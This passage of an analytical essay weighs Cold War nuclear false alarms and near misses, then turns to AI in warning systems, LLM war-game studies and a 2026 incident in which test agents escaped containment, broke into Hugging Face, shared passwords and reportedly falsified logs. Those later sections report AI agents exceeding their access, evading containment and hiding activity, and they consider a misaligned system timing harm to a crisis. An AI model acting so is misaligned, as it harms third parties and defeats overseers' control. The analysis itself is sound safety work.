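Independent sensors offer better protection because they help even people whose prior is wrong. If working radars that detect 99 per cent of attacks show nothing, the frightened leader's estimate of the probability of an attack falls from 98 per cent back to 33, and he waits. This works only if the radars don't share the satellites' weakness and could have detected the missiles by then. Soviet radars couldn't have helped in the first 15 minutes of an American land-based attack, so a leader who refused to wait that long would have had only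 the satellites to go on. The Patriot crews were in a similar position. The Defense Science Board wrote that a battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone", with poor links to other radars that might have identified the aircraft.

Fewer false alarms also give an opponent fewer alerts to misread, however likely anyone thought an attack was before the alarm. If crews start their engines after nearly every serious alarm, a system with a hundredth as many false alarms would give Moscow about a hundredth as many unexplained engine starts to detect. The benefit would shrink if commanders came to trust the system so much that they ordered bombers to take off at once, but their response to each alarm would have to become far more drastic to cancel it out.

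Commanders can also keep the reliable system and use training to give crews practice with its failures. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that volunteers who had met a few failures during training checked the automation more carefully afterwards, though still not completely. After 2003, the Army added cases like the two shootings to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley writes that crews still made similar mistakes in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Simulated attacks can also be mistaken for real ones, as happened at NORAD in November 1979, unless the training equipment cannot send its output to the live displays.

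## How near the near misses were

The argument about reliable warning systems depended on the chance that a false alarm would lead to a launch, which nobody knows. A long list of close calls can suggest that this chance was low, although such lists often seem to show that it was high. If sixty alarms ended harmlessly, there were more opportunities for disaster than if only six had, but each one was probably less dangerous.

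The number of near misses depends on how people count them. In *Historical Case Study*, the political scientist Andrew Bennett lists thirteen situations in which someone might have used a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority. He counts the Cuban Missile Crisis as one situation, although by his count it contained twelve incidents.

### The steps that remained

How close a false alarm came to disaster depends on the steps that remained before a launch, and each step needs its own estimate. This table gives invented probabilities for those steps if an alarm like that of 3 June 1980 had come during an acute crisis.

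| What would have had to happen next | Evidence | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Officers fail to dismiss the alarm before it reaches the President | Many alarms, nearly all on quiet days | 1 in 20 |
| The President orders a launch within minutes | No known case | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2 |
| Crews fire before anyone can cancel the order | Drills | 9 in 10 |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives a chance of launch between 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 44. Better evidence about the officers or the crews would hardly narrow this range, because uncertainty about the President's decision alone accounts for a factor of 500.

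Blair quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces late in the Cold War, describing "a system structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch". Eisenhower in 1956 and Kennedy in 1962 were more cautious than some of their military advisers, but neither had to decide within minutes.

The submarine B-59 presents the same difficulty. Bennett uses the popular version of the story, in which Arkhipov was the only one of three officers to object to firing a nuclear torpedo. He asks whether this made the odds of nuclear use one in three, or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments. Nobody knows how the Americans would have responded to the torpedo, either. Kennedy put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. Bennett thinks this was roughly right for the danger aboard B-59, but Kennedy couldn't have known about that danger, so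 the agreement may be a coincidence.

Officials use such figures anyway. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons partly because it was concerned that Russia might use nuclear weapons. He added that nothing would be more serious, even if the probability had only risen from 5 to 15 per cent.

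### Luck and control

Sagan thought luck and hidden flaws both mattered. A flaw like the missing checks at Moorestown can go years without causing harm, giving managers a false impression of safety. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the crisis, credited its peaceful end to "plain dumb luck", according to Nautilus.

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous. Leaders who mistake a lucky escape for good management have little reason to avoid the same risk next time. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), which he wrote with three colleagues for Chatham House, argues that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol.

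The French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and rejected luck as the explanation for why nuclear weapons were not used. He found that the people in charge had nearly always been careful, and that none of the incidents had come very close to nuclear use. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

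Some cases are easy to classify as control or luck. Checking the displays against the sensors in November 1979 was control, and the distance a U-2 could glide over Siberia was luck. Petrov's case is harder. It could count as control, because the Soviet military had put an officer in that bunker to assess alarms, or as luck, because a different officer might have been on duty.

How near a near miss came to disaster depends on how many other officers would have done the same. Officers at all but one of about 30 Soviet command centres ignored the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s, which supports Tertrais's view of how people usually behave. But a failure rate of about 1 in 30 is alarming if the outcome depends on one person. If two officers had to make the same mistake independently, the rate would be about 1 in 900, so the number of remaining checks can matter more than the quality of any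 one of them.

People also draw opposite conclusions from Hart and Goldwater's 1980 Senate report. An article in Warrior Maven, a website on military affairs, cites the senators' finding that nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference, and calls claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated". Michael Wallace, a political scientist who modelled the risk of accidental war, told Peace Magazine in 1986 that the senators had found major malfunctions with trivial causes. (He got the years of the alarms and the price of the chip wrong.)

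The senators found both. The lack of a Missile Attack Conference is good evidence that the earlier checks worked when there was no political crisis, but it also means nobody knows how a President would have behaved in such a conference.

### What a record without a launch can rule out

If each alarm has a chance p of causing a launch, and the alarms are independent, the chance of getting through N of them safely is (1 − p)^N. A value of p is hard to believe if it would make the actual record less than 5 per cent likely. This gives an upper bound, with 95 per cent confidence, on the chance per alarm:

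Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

| Harmless alarms | Upper bound on the chance per alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 78 per cent |
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 50 | 6 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |

These figures are limits, not estimates. Five harmless alarms are also compatible with a chance of one in a million.

The many alarms on quiet days give a low bound only for quiet days. A bound for acute crises has to come from alarms during acute crises. The best-documented of these are the two missile reports of 28 October 1962, from Moorestown and Laredo. The Titan II scare, the klaxon at Volk Field and the Penkovsky telephone signal bring the total to five, though the warnings were of very different kinds.

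Even an upper bound of 78 per cent is probably too low, because the two reports were not independent. They reached the same headquarters on the same day, through the same improvised system, under the same president. If Kennedy was unusually cautious, that reduced the danger both times. Officers may have doubted the Laredo report partly because that morning's alarm had been false. If the two reports were so closely linked that the whole crisis counts as a single case, the upper bound is 95 per cent.

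The cases are few because acute crises are rare and governments hide what goes wrong in them. Bennett says that most known close calls are American largely because the United States has released the most documents, and that the least is known about countries such as China, India, Pakistan and Israel. His four examples of false alarms or misreadings during crises are the Cuban crisis, the Suez reports of 1956, the klaxon at Kincheloe in 1973 and Able Archer. The Suez story is unreliable, and nothing malfunctioned in Able Archer.

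### The selection problem

If a false alarm had led to a global nuclear war, few people would be alive to study it. Any historians alive today will therefore probably find no such war in the record, whether the risk was high or low.

Imagine 1,000 dangerous histories, in which the Cold War had a 50 per cent chance of ending in a war that nobody survived, and 1,000 safe ones, in which the chance was 1 per cent. People survive in 500 of the dangerous histories and 990 of the safe ones, and all of them find a record without such a war. The argument goes that this record can't help them work out which kind of history they live in, because they could not have found any other.

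The main objection is that their survival is evidence. Of the 1,490 histories with survivors, 990 are safe, so someone who began by thinking the two kinds of history equally likely should be about 66 per cent confident of living in a safe one. The philosopher John Leslie illustrated this with a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have lived to notice any other outcome, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss.

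Philosophers still disagree about this, partly because the answer depends on whether people should reason as if they might not have existed. The objection seems sound, but even if we accept it, surviving the whole Cold War only raises confidence from 50 to 66 per cent in this example.

The selection problem also applies only to the worst outcomes. An accidental nuclear explosion or the mistaken launch of one missile would have left most of the world alive to record it, and neither is known to have happened. Even a full-scale war in 1962 would probably have left many survivors.

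### Models of false alarms in a crisis

There have been too few crises to estimate the risk by counting them, so researchers have tried to calculate it from its parts. After six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980, US Navy lieutenant Barbara Marsh modelled the American warning system in her master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985).

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's figures to estimate that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

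That is only the chance of an alarm, and a war could follow only if leaders acted before officers found the error. Wallace told Peace Magazine that leaders would have less than a minute, and that a person with so little time would do no better than a computer. A few more minutes would matter a great deal, because on 3 June 1980 NORAD needed about three minutes to report that no sensor had detected anything.

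*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a more complete model. It treats false alarms as random events with a steady average rate, and multiplies that rate by the chance that each later check fails. Most inputs were uncertain, so the paper gives each one a range and runs the model 10,000 times with different values.

| Input | Values used | Basis |
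|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 | One such crisis in 50 years |
| Length of the crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Missile Display Conferences about a possible threat | 43 to 255 a year | American data, 1977–83 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | None in four of the years, two in each of the other three | The same data |
| Chance that leaders launch on a top-level false alarm in calm times | 1 in 3 on average | One case without a launch, the Norwegian rocket |
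| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100 per cent | No cases |

The median estimate was a 0.9 per cent chance of inadvertent nuclear war each year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Assuming that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times lowered the median to 0.3 per cent. Over forty years, a yearly chance of 0.02 per cent compounds to less than 1 per cent, and a yearly chance of 7 per cent compounds to about 95 per cent.

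The estimated chance of a launch in a crisis shows why the range is so wide. Barrett and colleagues had no cases to learn from, so they treated every probability from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely, which averages 50 per cent. If the true figure is 1 per cent, the crisis part of the average risk is one-fiftieth as large.

The model also assumes that one kind of sensor would be enough to alarm leaders in a crisis. The researchers quote Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and needed positive signs from any two to report an attack with high confidence. If Blair was right, a single false alarm from satellites or radars would be enough in a crisis, when intelligence might already point to war.

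Another important input is the time officers have to resolve an alarm. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time officers need. If y is 3.5 minutes, about 40 per cent of alarms remain unresolved after 3.25 minutes, a typical decision time in the model for a submarine attack on the United States. Only 0.3 per cent remain unresolved after 20.25 minutes, the typical decision time for an attack with land-based missiles. In the model, the median annual risk would therefore fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. Such comparisons are more useful than the totals because the figures being compared depend on many of the same doubtful inputs.

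The total could be too high or too low. The model assumes that Soviet procedures were roughly equivalent to American ones and included launch on warning in a crisis, which would bias the estimate upward if Podvig is right that Soviet plans required nuclear explosions first. It also treats crises and false alarms as unconnected. This biases the estimate downward, because the crisis of October 1962 caused most of the mishaps that accompanied it.

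Reducing the number of false alarms in the model lowers the estimated risk by less than one would expect. With fewer past alarms, the researchers have fewer examples of officers stopping one, so the model gives a lower probability that officers would stop the next. This effect comes from the researchers' lack of data, which distinguishes it from the argument that reliable systems make rare alarms more dangerous because officers trust their equipment too much.

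The historical record is only a weak test of these results. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war ruled out, with 95 per cent confidence, only annual risks above 8 per cent. Extending the record to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6 per cent.

Other researchers have aimed for less precision. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, warns that the methods engineers use for nuclear power stations are difficult to apply to deterrence. He has estimated the risk of nuclear war from all causes, including deliberate ones, at around 1 per cent a year. He claims only that the order of magnitude is right, and considers 10 per cent a year almost surely too high. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and list 60 historical incidents, which they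 present as a first step towards an estimate.

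## AI inside warning and command systems

The closest modern counterpart to NORAD's faulty displays would be an AI system between the sensors and the person who can order a launch. It could sort sensor data, for example by classifying an infrared flash as a missile or as sunlight on a cloud. It could summarise a crisis by combining radio intercepts, satellite pictures and troop movements into one assessment. It could also compare possible responses and recommend one to commanders.

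When an AI system classifies sensor data, officers can check the result against another kind of sensor. A summary is harder to check because the reader can't see what it leaves out. Advice is the hardest to check because sensor data can't show what a government ought to do.

### What officials have said

As head of US Strategic Command, which took over SAC's nuclear role, General Anthony Cotton said AI could automate data collection, streamline processing and speed up sharing with allies (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). He also called for research into cascading errors and into how AI might indirectly affect nuclear decisions. Other nuclear powers have mostly spoken in general terms about using AI for summaries and advice, describing it as a tool that helps people make faster and better-informed decisions.

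It isn't clear how far any government has integrated AI into its nuclear warning and command systems. In *Mending the "Broken Arrow"*, Kahn (2022) wrote that no country had yet put machine learning into its early warning systems, nuclear command or nuclear-armed vehicles. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* said only that militaries were "potentially" integrating AI into nuclear command.

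Governments have been clearer about the launch decision. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of unofficial talks convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing prepared the ground for this statement. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some such commitment.

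Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he also described the rule as covering only a "major military operation". China's state news agency reported that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

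VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The reported remarks don't mention nuclear weapons, so the 2024 sentence remains the more specific commitment.

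"Human control" is also ambiguous. A person "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before the system takes it, while a person "on the loop" can only stop it, as with the Patriot's automatic mode in 2003. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what governments mean by such terms.

None of these commitments clearly limits the use of AI to sort data, summarise a crisis or give advice. A president could make the launch decision alone and still depend on AI for all information about the attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, but Podvig's reconstruction of the June 1980 alarms suggests one.

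### From random numbers to an AI assessment

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig argues that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Officers in June 1980 had satellite and radar data that showed no attack, but they still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. He imagines the display showing a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead. An officer who doubted the assessment could call NORAD, but the call might not resolve the doubt if NORAD didn't know how the system had reached it.

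Suppose the screen warns that an attack on American command centres is likely within the hour. The table lists the clues that exposed the false alarm of 3 June 1980, with an assessment of whether each would still help.

| Clue in June 1980 | With the AI assessment |
|---|---|
| The sensors had detected no launch | No help, because the system is predicting a launch that hasn't happened yet |
| The numbers didn't fit the pattern of an attack | Probably lost, because a system trained on attack scenarios may make errors that resemble them |
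| Different command posts' displays showed different attacks | Lost if every post receives the same assessment |
| Missiles had supposedly landed, but nobody had felt them | Lost, because no missile is supposed to have landed |
| NORAD's own screen showed no missiles | Weaker, because NORAD could check the data going in but not the reasoning |

If the system falsely reported missiles in flight, officers could refute it with satellite and radar data, as they did in 1980, provided they still received that data separately. A false forecast of an attack is harder to refute because there is no launch to check yet, and it could lead commanders to raise the alert level.

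Podvig is right that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee safety, but people did catch the false alarms of June 1980 before any bomber took off. He also thinks AI may differ from older computers only in degree. In his view, the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than the technology. People who expect an attack at any minute will write checklists that favour acting on a doubtful warning, whatever system produced it.

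### The case for AI in early warning

Marion Messmer argues in the Chatham House article that AI could recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more data, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Several past alarms support her argument. In May 1967 forecasters took about ten minutes to identify the sun as the cause of the radar interference, and software with access to solar observations might have done it in seconds. In 1995 a system that matched radar tracks with announced launches might have recognised the Norwegian research rocket, if someone had entered Norway's notice of the launch.

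Both examples may need only a good database and fixed rules. Messmer distinguishes rules-based systems, which give consistent answers that others can replicate, from neural networks, which learn patterns from data in ways that are hard to trace. Rules-based systems may therefore provide some of the benefit without the opacity that worries Podvig.

The model by Barrett and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the benefit of resolving alarms faster. A system that halved the average time officers need to resolve an alarm would cut the share still unresolved after 3.25 minutes from 40 per cent to 16. But if it also raised two and a half times as many alarms, the number still unresolved at that point would be the same as before.

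Leaders would get the extra minutes only if the time were not used for something else. Kahn warns that faster processing creates an incentive to remove people from the process. Saltini and Pan expect states that feel militarily weaker to accept more risk from AI in exchange for speed.

Messmer's case depends on a better understanding of the risks. She worries that operators may lack the time or information to challenge a wrong answer, both of which the Patriot crews lacked in 2003. She also worries about the shortage of data from nuclear crises.

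AI is easier to justify for work further from the launch decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) mentions planning and predictive maintenance, although he too wants people to keep making the critical decisions.

### Learning to recognise an attack nobody has seen

A neural network learns from examples, but there are no examples of a real nuclear missile attack on a country with a modern warning system. None of the thousands of routine missile conferences at NORAD in 1979 and the first half of 1980 involved an attack. A system that always reported "no attack" would have been right every time, but it would have been useless because it could never detect a real one.

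No one has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated ones, and it would learn their idea of what an attack looks like. It might miss a real attack that looked different. It might also be very confident that an attack was real when it received false data that matched the simulations, such as the exercise data that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979. Testing it on more simulations wouldn't reveal either problem.

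Peacetime provides plenty of harmless examples, but Messmer points out that peacetime data differ from crisis data. Suppose a system looks for three signs of attack: bombers moving to other airfields, submarines leaving port and a burst of coded radio traffic. Each sign appears on 1 day in 100 in peacetime and would appear on 9 days in 10 before an attack. If the system treats the signs as independent, seeing all three multiplies its estimate of the odds of an attack by 90 × 90 × 90, or 729,000.

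If a frightened opponent in a crisis takes these precautions on half of all days without planning to attack, the three signs should multiply the odds by only 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 6. A system that had learned what was normal in peacetime would overstate the evidence by a factor of 125,000, just when leaders were most likely to consult it. Engineers could correct for this if they knew how often such false signs appear in crises, but there have been too few crises to estimate that.

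Brookings warns of a different problem, that AI might learn the military doctrine of its day too well. In October 1962 most of Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes on Cuba, and a system trained on their assumptions might have recommended the same. The article also argues that such a system would probably not have matched Petrov's judgement in 1983. That example is weaker, because Petrov had been trained to expect a massive attack, and AI could have learned this too. Brookings accepts that very good AI might show more restraint than some people.

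### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested AI systems, mostly large language models, as advisers or leaders in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

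At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne admits that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause of the difference.

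The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one. Only the model that made the choice knew the change was an accident. Actions reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and some models planned to exploit the reckless reputation that an accident had given them. Every game was set in a crisis, so the results can't show whether opponents would have interpreted the same accident differently in calmer times.

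Jensen and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose a course of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

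GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but recommended using them in less than 2 per cent of its answers to questions from Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the length of the games, since a 2 per cent chance on each turn gives a 28 per cent chance of at least one use over 16 turns. The rules probably explain much of the rest, because the side that chose the more forceful action in Payne's game gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Neither figure estimates what a model would do in a real command post.

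The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A commander who asked only once would miss this. Repeating the question would reveal the inconsistency, much as conflicting displays helped officers in June 1980. But five matching answers would be weak confirmation, because all five would share any flaw in the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

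The country being advised also made a large difference. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, though the gap may partly reflect those countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. In an earlier experiment, summarised in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), models ran eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis. All of the models escalated, in no predictable pattern.

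Such studies are good evidence that a model's restraint in one setting doesn't guarantee restraint in another. They can't show whether AI advice is worse than human advice, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same choices. They also provide little evidence about how officers would use the advice, and none about how well AI would sort sensor data.

### A ceiling on the chance of an accidental launch

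Because pledges of human control leave so much undefined, Saltini and Pan want governments to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 a year. They take the idea from civil nuclear power, where the US regulator decided in 1986 that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. Governments could choose how to meet the limit, with or without AI.

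Analysts would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts with an error and follows it through each check that might stop it. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Step | Independent checks | Linked checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI falsely reports an attack | Once a year | Once a year |
| Backup systems miss the error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Officers also miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
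| Leaders order a launch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Chance of a launch each year** | **1 in 10,000,000** | **1 in 200,000** |

In the second column, officers trust the backup systems and look less carefully once those systems agree with the AI. That alone makes the risk 50 times the ceiling. If leaders in a crisis would also order a launch half the time, the risk becomes another 500 times higher, reaching 1 in 400 a year.

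No safety record could confirm that a system met the ceiling of 1 in 10,000,000 a year, because showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Existing systems may be far above the ceiling, since the median estimate by Barrett and colleagues, 0.9 per cent a year, is 90,000 times higher.

Saltini and Pan accept that these methods are poor at measuring human and organisational failures. They say that even if governments find they can't calculate the risk with any confidence, the attempt would be useful because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is a good reason to attempt the calculation, but the result would be a weak basis for a treaty. Saltini and Pan object that nobody can verify pledges of human control, but nobody could verify a number calculated from secret information about warning systems either.

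Their broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, is more practical because it requires comparing risks, not calculating an exact total. A government could run an AI system beside its existing one for several years, without connecting it to the command posts, and count the errors each made. But most of the data would come from days without a crisis.

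## Where the comparison with misaligned AI holds and where it breaks

An AI system that misreads a flash or gives bad advice does no damage until a person acts on its mistake. Companies now also build agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. An agent could do damage directly if it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

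In the Cold War cases, technical faults and political conflict made each other more dangerous. The same may happen with advanced AI, which will also have faults and which companies are building during a rivalry between the United States and China. The strength of this analogy depends on how similar the causes of danger are, and the difference between missile hardware and AI software matters little. The more important questions are whether a frightened government would misinterpret an AI accident and whether the checks that exposed false alarms would work on an AI agent.

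### Earlier uses of the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early attempts to control a new technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules, but none of these areas is about false alarms. The nearest match is work on whether accident-reporting systems from nuclear power and aviation could be adapted to AI. Hatz's search may partly explain the gap, since the keywords she lists include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about accidents or warning systems.

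Hatz found that the methods "vary considerably". Some works study one treaty or period closely, some compare several industries, and others use nuclear history mainly to support a policy proposal. She doesn't grade their quality, so the number of works is weak evidence of how good the analogy is. She repeats warnings from some of them that history offers no direct counterfactuals, that there is only one nuclear history to learn from, and that its records may be biased. The last warning applies to near misses, because so much of the evidence about October 1962 comes from Sagan.

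Critics of the comparison say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different, because AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies build it, and it is much harder to detect than a bomb. Hatz replies that a comparison can supply useful concepts, or show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, even if the two technologies are not closely alike. That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to a prediction that faults and conflict will combine again, which requires the causes to be similar.

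### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the test measured the hacking abilities of several models and that the environment was meant to keep them off the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

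| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents begin leaving one another messages through a shared internal service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised service offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different weakness |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
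| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, links it to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI says the agents' actions were an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for answers, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

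The intrusion is good evidence that agents can take real, unauthorised action. It can't show how such action would combine with political conflict, because it was not a military crisis and no government thought war was near. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

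OpenAI's repairs failed to contain its agents, much as NORAD's new program failed to catch the error in June 1980. The agents got out again a day after testing resumed, but they found a new way out, whereas NORAD's equipment had repeated the same kind of error.

### Haste, suspicion and secrecy

Rivalry seems likely to cause haste in AI development, as it did in the Cold War. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' mathematical model of a technology race, in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the model, safety work can increase total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

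According to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that slowing development had been a real competitive disadvantage. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, answered calls for a slowdown with "Development is paramount". Still, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had slowed down in recent months, so competition makes restraint harder but not impossible.

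Rivalry could also lead people to relax safeguards, as the crews at Malmstrom did in October 1962. The July 2026 case is weak evidence of this. OpenAI turned off safeguards to measure something, and nothing published shows that its staff let the test continue on 27 June because they feared a competitor.

Governments would probably read ambiguous AI accidents as hostile, as they have with aircraft and radar interference. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a strategy in Hatz's review proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, could make this worse. Under it, the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. If governments expected such attacks, ordinary breakdowns would look like sabotage. Suppose accidents stop a country's largest AI project ten times a year. If its officials expect sabotage once in ten years, they should think a stoppage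 is 99 per cent likely to be an accident. If they expect sabotage once a month during a crisis, that figure falls to about 45 per cent.

American officials already expect hostile AI from China. Treasury Secretary Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times, spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. An accident involving a Chinese agent would therefore look suspicious from the start. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that Australia has accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally, but a rival would have had more reason to suspect the American government.

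The evidence about secrecy is mixed. The Air Force's reports on October 1962 left out the false alarms, whereas OpenAI published a 37-page account of its own failure. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published another 91 pages (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI said, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the intrusion and was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Outsiders depend mostly on what OpenAI chose to tell them about those earlier weeks.

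Military accidents would probably stay more secret. Hatz cites a study by Ding, who found that governments needed a lot of trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because each risked exposing sensitive information. Explaining what a military AI agent had done wrong could carry the same risk.

### A fault that could choose its moment

A faulty chip has no aims and can't detect a crisis, so it doesn't time its faults to coincide with one. Suppose that a 30-day crisis comes once in 50 years, and that a serious fault occurs once a year on a random day. A fault will then fall during a crisis about once in 600 years. A misaligned system that benefited from confusion and could wait for a crisis might act in every one, which would be once in 50 years.

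The contrast with the Cold War is smaller than these figures suggest, because the alert of October 1962 itself caused most of the mishaps that occurred during it. The response to a crisis could also cause an AI failure if a system were rushed into service, even if the system did not choose to fail.

To time its actions to a crisis, an AI system would have to understand the political situation, gain something from the confusion and hide what it was doing. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified logs to conceal their activity, so there is some evidence that AI systems can hide what they do. But as far as anyone has shown, those agents were only trying to solve a test, and an international crisis would not have helped them, so the case for deliberate timing is still theoretical.

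Cold War planners did worry about one kind of component with its own aims, a disloyal or deranged officer. Rules that require two people to act together rely on the second officer being unlikely to share the first one's intentions, but two copies of the same AI model might well have the same intentions.

Copies of a model may share unintentional errors too, so they can't check one another as well as a radar can check a satellite's warning. If a model misjudges 1 case in 100, five systems with that error rate and independent errors would all misjudge the same case about once in ten billion cases. But if half the model's errors come from a flaw that every copy has, five copies would all be wrong in about 1 case in 200.

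Using different models as checks may not be enough if they can communicate. OpenAI found that agents based on two of its models took part in the intrusion, and that agents in separate tests had passed one another tools and passwords. Engineers can build checks that don't depend on a similar model, such as simple programs, physical switches and people who can see the original data. OpenAI concluded that its security controls had to be independent of one another, which is the reasoning behind two-sensor confirmation.

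### Real actions and the cost of waiting

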